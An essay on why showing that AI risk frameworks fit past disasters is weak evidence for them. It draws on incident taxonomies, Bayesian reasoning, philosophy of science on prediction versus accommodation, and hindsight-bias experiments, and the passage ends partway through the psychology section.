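# Why retrospective case fitting is weak evidence for AI risk frameworks

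## How AI risk frameworks are tested on past disasters

An AI risk framework is a structured account of what can go wrong with artificial intelligence, why it goes wrong, or what would prevent it. Governments, companies and researchers have published many of them, from short lists of harms to management systems such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As evidence that a framework is good, its developers often show that it accounts for accidents and scandals that have already happened.

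A list of 100 failures from the AIGovOps Foundation, a small AI governance body, begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, a piece of flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. According to the foundation, the root cause was that Boeing concealed a safety-critical change to MCAS from regulators and pilots, and certification did not catch the danger. It says a "checklist receipt", apparently a record that somebody has attested by hand to a list of checks, would have forced explicit sign-off on the change.

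That may be sensible, but whoever wrote the entry already knew that MCAS belonged on the checklist. Retrospective case fitting means supporting a framework in this way, by showing that it accounts for events whose outcome was already known.

A taxonomy is a framework, or part of one, that only sorts risks, harms or causes into categories. An incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did, though the public databases that collect incidents define the term differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which draws mostly on news reports, and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) both treat an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC definition adds that the event has become public. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses a broader definition and gathers its entries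 automatically. The definition affects which harms are recorded. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that harms which build up over years, such as a slow loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in the AIID or the AIAAIC Repository.

### What a past case can bear on

Frameworks differ a great deal in how much their makers claim for them. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

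- coverage: the categories take in the harms that actually occur;
- cause: the causes that the framework names are the real ones;
- prediction: people who use the framework can tell what will happen next;
- prevention: using the framework would stop harm from happening.

These are four different claims, not stronger and weaker versions of one. A list of harms can be complete without explaining how any of them comes about. An accurate theory of causes may be useless to a safety officer who cannot observe those causes in time.

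Past cases most directly test a framework's coverage, because an event that fits no category exposes a gap. Li and colleagues merged two existing taxonomies of harm and worked through 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Several magazines had closed their online submission portals because machine-written stories were swamping the editors. No category in the literature that Li and colleagues had reviewed captured this, so they added one called "overburdening ecosystems". Such a test works only when the categories are narrow enough to exclude some events. If a taxonomy includes a category for "other societal harm", no event will expose a gap in it.

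Causes are harder to establish. Li and colleagues recorded the technical or human failure that contributed most directly to each harm, but they acknowledge that causes often cannot be inferred from public reports. Sometimes the reports do not even establish the harm. In those cases the coders assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, they treated the advice as wrong and the user as seriously harmed. This convention is defensible for cataloguing harms but gives a theory of causes little support. A full accident investigation provides much better evidence, but even then, finding that a factor was present does not show that it made the difference.

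A past case can show that a framework predicts well only if the case was withheld from the people who built the framework or happened after they had finished. For example, in 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a taxonomy of AI system failures based on 283 reported incidents. When Li and colleagues adapted it for generative AI, they had to add a group of failures arising from how people use the systems. That group was the largest, and malicious use alone accounted for 198 codes across the 499 incidents. Raji and colleagues had confined themselves to engineering failures and were not forecasting anything, but a reader who took the taxonomy's good fit with 283 past incidents as a guide to the next 499 would have missed the largest group of failures.

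In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI systems of every kind, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that the person using the system was usually the one harmed, and that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had never used the system, and that malice was the most frequent single failure. They attribute the difference to generative AI itself. If they are right, a pattern found across hundreds of incidents stopped holding once the technology changed.

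The claim that the checklist receipt would have prevented the 737 MAX crashes is the hardest to support from history, because the receipt was not used in the aircraft's development. The crashes are at most evidence that the relevant information existed and that somebody could have asked for it. We can only guess whether managers under commercial pressure would have answered truthfully, and whether anyone would then have delayed the aircraft. Comparing organisations that used the framework with similar ones that did not would provide better evidence.

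### How the makers of taxonomies checked their work

Many taxonomies claim only to describe, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to predict anything. For example, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms, "as distinguished from causes or risks", and is meant to give journalists, campaigners and the general public a vocabulary they can use. It divides nine types of harm, including physical, psychological and reputational harm, into sixty-nine narrower ones.

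How do people check such a scheme? Li and colleagues give an overview of fourteen taxonomies and the methods behind each. For nine of the fourteen they list no work on incidents at all. The makers of those nine reviewed literature, analysed policies, held workshops or interviewed experts; one group worked from eight government policies and sixteen company policies. Four taxonomies involved annotating incidents, which means assigning real events to the proposed categories. The numbers are small:

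- 39 incidents for the AIAAIC taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues;
- 41 for a scheme that classifies the causes of failures in the AIID;
- about 100 for a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University;
- 35 for a taxonomy of harms from speech generators.

The remaining taxonomy, on privacy, came from a systematic review of far more incidents (321), but its categories were derived from those same incidents.

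Abercrombie and colleagues started with the AIAAIC Repository, which had more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Over nine rounds between February and April 2024, a volunteer working group produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents from the same repository. Some of these incidents were picked at random, and others because they looked clearly different from one another. The group then compared answers, measured how far the annotators agreed, and reworded definitions where they disagreed.

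Revising a taxonomy while applying it to past incidents is a good way to clarify its vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of coverage. The incidents came from the collection that had informed the taxonomy, so they were unlikely to contain many surprises. The working group also kept revising the taxonomy, so the final version had not yet been tested on a case it might fail to fit. Abercrombie and colleagues note that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy, and they expect to need to add new types of harm.

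A paper can move quickly from describing incidents to advising on prevention. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* pairs a review of incidents with a list of six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from integrating a system into its setting). CSET concludes that no one-size-fits-all approach to prevention will be enough. The incidents support this conclusion, since a measure that addresses one of several causes leaves the others in place, but they don't show which measures would prevent harm from any of these causes.

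### Two small bodies that claim more

Other groups use past cases to argue that their framework works. Two small foundations do this without restraint, though neither is typical of the field.

The Real Safety AI Foundation's *Safety is not artificial here* presents a framework of four checkpoints for preventing harm in technology development. The foundation says the checkpoints work whether the people involved care about ethics or profits. It also says that 138 historical cases spanning more than 5,000 years validate the checkpoints with "100% identifiability", which presumably means that the framework could have identified the harm in advance in every case.

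A perfect score is weak evidence if every case on the list ended in harm, because a procedure that raised the alarm over every project in history would also score 100%. Unless someone hid the endings from the scorers, they also knew what harm had occurred when they judged whether it could have been identified in advance. People who know an outcome tend to find it more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

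Adding more cases does not by itself strengthen the evidence. The Real Safety AI Foundation's *Comprehensive Harm Database* contains 312 cases, from ancient Sumer to Silicon Valley, and the foundation describes the mechanisms of negligence across them as "startlingly consistent". The consistency may be real, but it could also come from the method, because an analyst who asks the same questions about every case will tend to get similar answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require some cases that could have come out differently.

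The foundation also claims that its framework would return 4,000 to 20,000 times the investment, citing more than $200 billion in "preventable" corporate settlements. If the ratio compares those settlements with the cost of running the framework, the implied total cost is roughly $10 million to $50 million. The calculation counts every settlement as money the framework would have saved, so it assumes that the framework would have prevented the harms. Even if the framework identified every harm, that would not show it could have prevented them, because a company can identify a danger and carry on.

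The AIGovOps list is more informative in one respect, because each entry gives a cause, a source and a remedy that anyone can read. The first twenty entries all prescribe a checklist receipt, alone or with a similar record, but the foundation claims different effects for it. In thirteen entries, the foundation writes only that the receipt would have documented, captured, shown or caught the problem. In six, it writes that the receipt would have forced or required somebody to review, test or sign something. In the remaining entry, on Volkswagen's emissions software, it writes that a shipment would have been blocked.

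That entry is also among the least convincing. Volkswagen deliberately designed the software to detect emissions tests and cheat on them, which the foundation itself calls fraud. A checklist would probably not have stopped people who were prepared to deceive a regulator. The same worry applies to Boeing, whose offence, according to the foundation, was concealment, and to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose insiders misused customers' assets.

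The list has other oddities that weaken it as evidence. FTX and the collapse of the Terra Luna cryptocurrency are not AI failures in any ordinary sense. Two separate entries on Tesla cite the same safety recall. The entry on the Apple Card, which drew accusations of bias against women in setting credit limits, records that New York's financial regulator found no violations of fair lending law, but prescribes the receipt anyway. A remedy fits too easily if it fits a fraud, a coding error, a late software project and an allegation that the regulator did not uphold. These problems don't make checklists a bad idea, but the length of the list adds very little to the case for them.

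### Lessons without a claim of validation

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) claim much less from past disasters. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, draws on decades of research into industrial accidents to set out six "unlearned lessons" for AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a standard measure of a model's performance.) The lessons concern poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, cultures that suppress bad news, the mistaken belief that safe components make a safe system, and the habit of pushing responsibility down to operators and users. Kroll and colleagues pair each lesson with past disasters and with practices they see in AI companies today.

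Kroll and colleagues also discuss the 737 MAX, as an example of distorted incentives. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the new subsystem, and that Boeing cited the subsystem's record in a military tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence. The AIGovOps Foundation uses the same crashes to illustrate a missing sign-off. Both readings fit, but they suggest quite different remedies. If incentives were the root cause, there is reason to doubt that another form would have helped. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that documentation can support safety but can also become an empty ritual, and that whether it helps is an empirical question.

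One of their cases counts directly against the simple claim that a working check prevents disaster. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after interest rates had risen and it had sold bonds at a loss.

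Kroll and colleagues make the causal claim that all six factors have contributed to catastrophes. They also claim that closer examination shows the risks were well known beforehand. Their evidence for this second claim is uneven, as expected in such a broad survey. It is strongest where a record predates the disaster, as with the bank's stress test or the engineers' repeated warnings against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. In other cases, the reader has to trust later reconstructions. Kroll and colleagues also note that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, finding them in a company is not enough to forecast a disaster there.

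Kroll and colleagues do not offer them as one either. They describe their taxonomy as not exhaustive, insist that safety practices can reduce risk but never "solve" it, and call the validation of new governance practices a critical open research problem. They leave open whether STAMP, an established method for analysing accidents as failures of control across a whole system, will carry over to AI. Their boldest claim about evidence is that studies of practitioners "validate" the six lessons as the key barriers to safer AI. In those studies, practitioners struggle with their tools and find that organisational incentives hinder their work, which is good evidence about what practitioners find difficult but weaker evidence about what leads to catastrophe.

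They also identify a difficulty that would remain even if every framework were carefully trialled. An accident shows conclusively that a safety practice failed, but a year without accidents may mean that the practice worked or only that nothing happened to test it. They propose studying how risk frameworks perform inside the organisations that use them.

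## What agreement with past cases can prove

A framework may fit an accident because it is right, or because it would have fitted almost any accident. To find out what a particular fit is worth, a reader has to compare two probabilities: how probable the fit is if the framework is right, and how probable it is if the framework is wrong. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

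odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the odds stay where they were, however neatly the case fits.

The calculation requires a specific claim, because a case that exposes a gap in a taxonomy may be irrelevant to whether any particular safeguard works.

### Twenty easy fits and one risky prediction

Suppose a correct framework fits 98% of past disasters, and a determined analyst can make an incorrect one fit 95% of them. Each independent fit then multiplies the odds that the framework is correct by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Twenty such fits multiply the odds by about 1.9. A reader who initially gave the framework a one in five chance of being correct would now give it a little under one in three.

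Now suppose someone uses the framework to make a prediction that has a 60% chance of coming true if the framework is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the prediction comes true, the odds that the framework is right go up by a factor of 6, and the same reader moves from 20% to 60%. It would take about 58 of the easy fits to do as much. The prediction was far from certain even if the framework was right, but its success is strong evidence because it was much less likely if the framework was wrong.

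In the first example, a case that does not fit has a probability of 2% if the framework is right and 5% if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the framework is right by 0.4. One such case cancels about thirty fits, so readers of a list of successes need to know whether any misfits were left out.

The result also depends heavily on the 95%, which nobody has measured. At 90%, twenty fits multiply the odds by 5.5, and at 97%, by 1.2. If a wrong framework would fit every case just as a right one would, no number of fits changes the odds, and that includes the 138 historical cases that the Real Safety AI Foundation counts in its favour.

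Twenty fits are weaker evidence if they are not independent. An analyst who reads "poor oversight" generously in the first case will probably read it generously in the next nineteen. At the extreme, if one generous reading settles all twenty cases, the twenty fits provide no more evidence than one.

### How easily a list of causes fits

Chance alone could produce a figure like 95%. Suppose a framework lists ten possible causes of disaster, such as time pressure, weak oversight and poor documentation. Each is present in 30% of all organisations, whether or not anything goes wrong there, and the ten occur independently. The chance that a random organisation has none of them is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%. At least one will therefore turn up in about 97% of cases, even if none of the ten has anything to do with disasters.

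One matching case can provide much stronger evidence for a framework that names three causes in advance and requires all three. If each cause is present in 30% of organisations, independently of the others, all three occur together in 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the framework is right, all three precede every disaster, so finding them before one disaster multiplies the odds that it is right by about 37. For the ten-cause framework, one matching case multiplies those odds by at most 1.03.

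A reader may not be able to tell whether an analyst picked the three causes before or after looking at the organisation. An analyst who looks first will find at least three of the ten listed causes in about 62% of organisations, and the write-up would look just like a successful test of a three-cause theory.

Real causes tend to occur together. A company in a hurry probably also has poor documentation. This clustering lowers the 97% and raises the 2.7%, and if the causes always occurred together, both figures would be 30%. But more common causes raise the share of firms with at least one. If the six factors that Kroll and colleagues name were independent and each present in half of all firms, 98% of firms would have at least one. Finding the true figure requires data on organisations that did not suffer a disaster, which is one reason comparison cases matter.

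Psychologists have the same difficulty with mathematical models of behaviour. Many of these models contain free parameters, which are numbers the theory leaves open and researchers set from the data. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit alone does not show three things readers need to know: how many outcomes the theory could not fit, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether the theory could have fitted any other plausible result. They found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. They recommend working out which outcomes the theory excludes, then checking whether plausible alternatives to the actual result would have contradicted it.

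A verbal framework has free parameters too, though nobody writes them down as numbers. An analyst has to decide how broad "inadequate oversight" is, how far back to trace a cause, and whether a warning counts if it reached the wrong department. The analyst can make these choices differently for every accident, which makes each one a little easier to fit.

### Popper's objection to theories that always fit

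In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, Karl Popper (1957) recalls a conversation with Alfred Adler, the Viennese psychologist who traced much of human conduct to feelings of inferiority. In 1919 Popper told Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit this theory. Adler analysed it easily without having seen the child, and said he was confident because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

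Popper's point was that Adler had interpreted each earlier case using his theory and then counted it as support for that theory. Popper compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Sigmund Freud's theory explained both men just as easily. Admirers were impressed that the two theories always fitted, but Popper came to see this as their weakness.

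Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it ruled out some possible observations. It implied that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If they had found no shift, that would have refuted the theory. Popper therefore held that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

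One can ask a framework's developers what accident would make them withdraw it. A framework might, for example, blame disasters on missing sign-offs. It fits if the company had no sign-off, but it also fits if the company had one and the analyst decides it was a formality. Normal accident theory, an influential account of why complex systems fail, faces the same criticism.

Popper allowed that much of what Freud and Adler noticed might be important. An untestable framework may likewise give people a useful vocabulary or remind an engineer to look at something. The lecture is less helpful on how much credibility a theory should gain by passing a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that Popper did not think evidence could make a theory even probable, so judging how much a past case supports a framework requires a different account.

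### Can old evidence support a new theory?

Past cases can support a theory even when everybody already knows about them. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts over time by more than Isaac Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for over half a century when Einstein accounted for it in 1915. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, reports that other physicists found Einstein's argument enormously forceful, and conjectures that without it the British would never have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919. Copernicus also argued from old observations, and Newton from laws of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler had already established.

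Glymour raised these cases as a problem for Bayesians, who hold that evidence supports a theory when it makes the theory more probable. In their formula, the probability of a theory T given evidence e is:

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

If everybody already knows the evidence e, then P(e) is 1, and so is P(e given T), where T is the theory. Bayes' theorem then makes P(T given e) equal to P(T), so old evidence could never support a new theory. Glymour rightly calls this result absurd.

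An obvious fix is to use the probability that e would have had if nobody had known it yet. This is easy for a coin toss, where we can use the probability just before the toss, but the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit did not become known at a single moment. Urbain Leverrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger figure around 1890, and Eric Doolittle nearly matched Newcomb's figure by another method in 1912. Glymour preferred the idea that scientists learn something new when they discover how an old fact connects with a new theory, although he thought the connection had to be more than logical implication.

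Several Bayesians deny that the puzzle is serious. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes it to an elementary error, and Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, maintains that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can solve it. *The Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, uses the likelihood ratio to argue that it makes no difference whether the fact or the theory came first. In its account, scientists first judged the fact irrelevant to the theory, which means a ratio of 1, and later realised that the fact was much more probable if the theory was true.

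This seems right for Mercury, and it means nobody can dismiss the 737 MAX crashes as evidence merely because they happened before a framework existed. But *Problem of Old Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, observes that if Bayesians treat every hypothesis as though it had existed from the start, a scientist can build a hypothesis from evidence and then count that same evidence in its favour.

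### Prediction and accommodation

To accommodate a fact is to build or adjust a theory so that it fits the fact. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it does. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicted something surprising could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible.

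Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment on the other side, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most people would trust the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person is far more likely to have a reliable method, strange as that would be.

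Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two forecasters then seem about equally credible, because anybody can see the pattern. Prediction mattered in the first version because the reader could not see what pattern, if any, the sequence followed. The corresponding question for a case list is whether a reader can see why these causes should lead to these accidents, or only that somebody has listed them together.

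Worrall (2006) argues in *Theory-Confirmation and History* that the problem is ad hoc adjustment, in which a theory's defenders write an awkward fact into it, and that the date of a discovery is irrelevant. Worrall starts from what philosophers call use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory, even if everybody knew it. Mercury's orbit is use-novel for general relativity because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory.

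As a strict rule this is too simple, since scientists legitimately use data to construct theories all the time. The wave theory of light leaves open the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist shines the light through two slits and measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. If the slits are a distance d apart and the screen is a distance D away, the wavelength is:

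λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

If we already accept the wave theory, the measurement is conclusive evidence for this wavelength, within experimental error, but it gives us no reason to accept the theory itself.

Creationists can likewise fit their theory to fossils. If God made the world in 4004 BC more or less as it is now, God must have put fossil-like patterns in the rocks. Worrall calls this the "Gosse dodge". The fossils give a convinced creationist excellent reason to adopt this version of creationism, but they give nobody a reason to become a creationist. Worrall therefore distinguishes two kinds of support. A fact gives conditional support when it supports a specific version of a theory for people who already accept the theory, and unconditional support when it supports the theory itself.

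A theory can earn unconditional support in two ways. First, after being adjusted to fit one fact, it can get another right. Astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet would have to be, and then found Neptune. Second, the fact can follow naturally from the theory's central idea. Mars occasionally seems to move backwards across the sky. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, this is what people on Earth should see whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at rest, needed an additional circle of a suitable size to reproduce the effect. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries.

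The 737 MAX crashes give conditional support to the checklist receipt that the AIGovOps Foundation prescribes for them. If receipts prevent disasters, the crashes are a good reason to require signed receipts for flight-control software, but they are not evidence that receipts prevent disasters. Likewise, the magazines swamped by machine-written stories were bound to fit the category that Li and colleagues created for them. The category would have stronger support if other coders, using the same definition, found that it also fit quite different events.

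Alan Musgrave objected that use-novelty makes evidence depend on biography. Two scientists might arrive at the same theory by different routes, and a fact would then support it for one of them but not the other. Worrall avoids this problem by asking whether anybody *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory. Musgrave proposed instead that a fact supports a theory only if the theory's best rival does not also imply it. Worrall thinks this goes too far, since a fact can support both theories without deciding between them. Analysts have attributed the 737 MAX crashes both to a missing sign-off and to distorted incentives. Despite their disagreement, both philosophers would conclude that the crashes alone give no reason to prefer either explanation.

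### Overfitting

Any set of past cases contains many details that are due to chance, such as a key employee being on leave, a supplier going bankrupt, or a message going to the wrong address. A theory that treats such details as part of the general pattern will fit the old cases well but new ones badly. This is called overfitting, and it is also a danger for models of past crises in other fields.

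In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory to fit it. Hitchcock and Sober ask whether Penny's theory is more likely to do well in future, and suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

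Sometimes we can just look. Statisticians can estimate how well a model will predict by taking its fit to the data and subtracting a penalty for complexity. The Akaike Information Criterion, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, is:

score = log P(data given the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one model has three parameters and a log-probability of −50, while another has nine and a log-probability of −46. The second fits better, but the first should predict better because its score is −53 and the second's is −55. If we can compare the scores of Penny's and Annie's theories in this way, or if the two theories are the same, it no longer matters who saw the data first.

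When we do not know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that her theory did not overfit the earlier data. Annie has produced no such evidence. Readers of an AI risk framework are usually closer to this position. They can read the framework, but they cannot count the adjustable parameters in a phrase like "organisational culture", and they have no formula for how large a penalty to subtract. They have to rely on less direct signs, and success with cases the developers had not seen is among the best available.

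### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), she writes that there is no evidence for a claim "if little if anything has been done" to rule out the ways it could be false.

Ronald Giere argued against accommodation on the grounds that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because the hypothesis was certain to fit them no matter what. But "no matter what" could mean "whatever the data were" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true", and Mayo gives an example where only the first holds. A teacher adds up the students' SAT scores, divides by the number of students and announces that the average is 1121. This procedure would have produced an average that matched any set of scores, but it would not have produced 1121 if the true average had been different.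 The data therefore prove the claim, barring an arithmetic error, even though the claim was built entirely from them.

By contrast, an old study of infant care looked for links between many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to look impressive by chance. Among a hundred unrelated pairs, about five would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers could well have announced a link whether or not it existed. Mayo (2025) traces much of the current trouble in science to the same source, flexible methods that make it easy to find impressive but spurious effects.

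Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for the infant study. Mayo answers that both definitions express the same idea. Whoever is right, searching a disaster for any of ten causes is much closer to the infant study than to calculating the class average.

Severity also helps to judge how people explain away a misfit. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse appeared to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision, although another philosopher, Robert Hudson, disputes that the evidence of damage was good enough. Whether the mirror was damaged can be debated separately from the theory. Immanuel Velikovsky's explanation could not be separated from his theory in this way. He believed that a giant comet had caused the disasters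 in the Old Testament, and when he found that other literate cultures had no record of them, he proposed that those cultures suffered from "collective amnesia". As Worrall recounts, Velikovsky identified the amnesiac cultures by checking which ones lacked the records. An analyst reasons the same way when they conclude that a review "cannot have been genuine" because a disaster followed it.

### Does it matter which came first?

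Some philosophers hold that only the content of the theory and the evidence matters. Colin Howson defends this view by comparing two theories that are equally probable at the start. One implies a fact outright, while the other has an open parameter that its supporters set using that fact. Setting the parameter makes the second theory more specific, which lowers its initial probability below that of the first. This explains why it is less credible afterwards, without any reference to who knew the fact or when.

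I think this argument succeeds against anyone who believes that a fact is stronger evidence just because it was discovered after the theory was proposed, but few people need to believe that. A more modest view, called weak predictivism, is that successful prediction is a *sign* of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Roger White, who defends this view, has called it uncontroversial, and even some critics of prediction concede that it may be correct. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall examines Maher's argument and finds no scientifically important way in which the order of events matters in itself.

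A reader who has a precise theory, a known set of alternatives and a full record of the data can calculate how strongly the theory is supported by its fit with past cases, without knowing how it was developed. The reader of a case list typically has none of these. The developers may have tried five versions of the framework before settling on one, or quietly dropped the cases that did not fit. Knowing how the framework was developed then gives the reader information that the published text does not.

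However, Finnur Dellsén points out that people who have made a prediction have a motive to find data that agree with it, whereas data that already existed are less likely to have been manipulated. So a framework's developers should not be the only people who decide whether a later accident fits its predictions.

### What a single case can do

Political scientists often have only a few wars or revolutions to study, and they have good reasons for taking single cases seriously. The simplest is that one case can prove that something is possible. The 737 MAX crashes proved that faulty sensor data and a piece of software could bring down a certified airliner, and no number of safe flights changes that. For an engineer deciding what to guard against, this proof may matter more than any theory. But it doesn't show how often such failures happen, or whether a given framework would have caught this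 failure.

One case can also refute a universal claim. The space shuttle Challenger disaster refutes the claim that disasters happen only because nobody foresaw the danger, since engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's stress test refutes the claim that a working check prevents disaster. A defender could reply that a check works only if managers act on it, which is reasonable but makes the claim nearly true by definition.

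Harry Eckstein called a case crucial if a theory is either most likely or least likely to succeed there. The sociologist Robert Michels, who believed that every large organisation comes under the control of a small group, studied socialist parties that were committed to internal democracy. Finding such control in those parties was much stronger evidence for his theory than finding it in an army would have been. For a framework built around independent review, a crucial case would be a company whose reviewers had money, access and the power to stop a release. A serious failure that got through their review would be strong evidence against the framework, whereas a failure at a company with no reviewers would give it almost no support.

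Process tracing is the most detailed way of using a single case. The investigator works out what each explanation implies about the steps between cause and outcome, then looks for evidence of those steps in documents, interviews and logs. Stephen Van Evera named the main kinds of test, which differ in their likelihood ratios.

An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to stay in contention. Suppose a trace has a 95% chance of turning up if the explanation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Finding the trace multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by only 1.9, but failing to find it multiplies them by 0.1. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, while failing one barely weakens it. If a trace has a 20% chance of turning up when the explanation is right and a 1% chance when it is wrong, finding it multiplies the odds by 20, and failing to find it multiplies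 them by 0.8.

Process tracing could help distinguish between two explanations of the 737 MAX crashes, which the crashes alone cannot do. If the problem was a missing sign-off, the record should show people who had the relevant information, were free to pass it on, and were never asked for it. If the problem was incentives, the record should show people raising the issue and managers overruling them because of cost or delay. A memo recording such a decision would favour the incentives explanation, because it would be surprising if the only problem were a missing sign-off. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the record would have to show whether adding the sign-off or changing the incentives would have prevented the crashes.

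Process tracing can draw evidence from a single case, but it gives much less support to a long list of disasters with a paragraph on each. It relies on details that are more likely under some explanations than others, and a one-paragraph summary usually leaves those details out. Even when process tracing explains one accident well, it cannot establish how common the cause is.

### When a past case is strong evidence

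An old accident can test a framework as hard as a new one can, provided that several things are true of it:

- The developers did not need the accident to arrive at the framework, and they settled the relevant definitions before anybody applied them to it.
- The framework excludes something that could plausibly have turned up in the record.
- A serious rival leads to a different expectation about the same record.
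- The decisive evidence comes from before the outcome, or from a source that did not depend on the analyst's theory.
- Readers can see every case that the developers tried, including the ones that did not fit.

Few cases will meet all five, but a case that meets some of them may still be useful. Silicon Valley Bank is strong evidence against the belief that detecting a danger is enough to prevent it, because the stress test came years before the collapse and the belief clearly rules out that outcome. It is much weaker evidence for any particular theory of why the risk department changed its assumptions. To choose between ambition, pressure from above and an honest mistake about interest rates, we would have to compare each explanation with what the people involved wrote at the time.

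A thorough accident report that a framework's developers have never read is valuable to them. Before opening it, they can write down which causes they expect to find, which findings would count against the framework, and what a rival framework would predict. They can do this only once with each report. If they revise the framework to fit what they found, they will need an unread report on another accident to test the revision.

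## Experiments on judging a disaster after the outcome is known

After developers read an accident report, they cannot easily tell what they would have expected to find in it. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s, usually by giving the same facts to two groups, only one of which knows the outcome. An analyst who asks whether a framework would have flagged a past disaster already knows the outcome, as that group does.

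### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave Israeli students accounts of about 150 words each, describing real events that they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others concerned a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. Each account came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

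Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each account into five groups. One group read only the account. The other four also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as what had really happened, so three of the four received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

Students who had not read an ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while students who believed that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4% chance, up from 21.3% among those who had not read an ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed without the ending, the more the ending changed its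 estimated odds.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 other students how each story ended, but this time asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who had not known the ending, had answered. Knowing the ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. The students overestimated both what they would have known without the ending and what other people had known.

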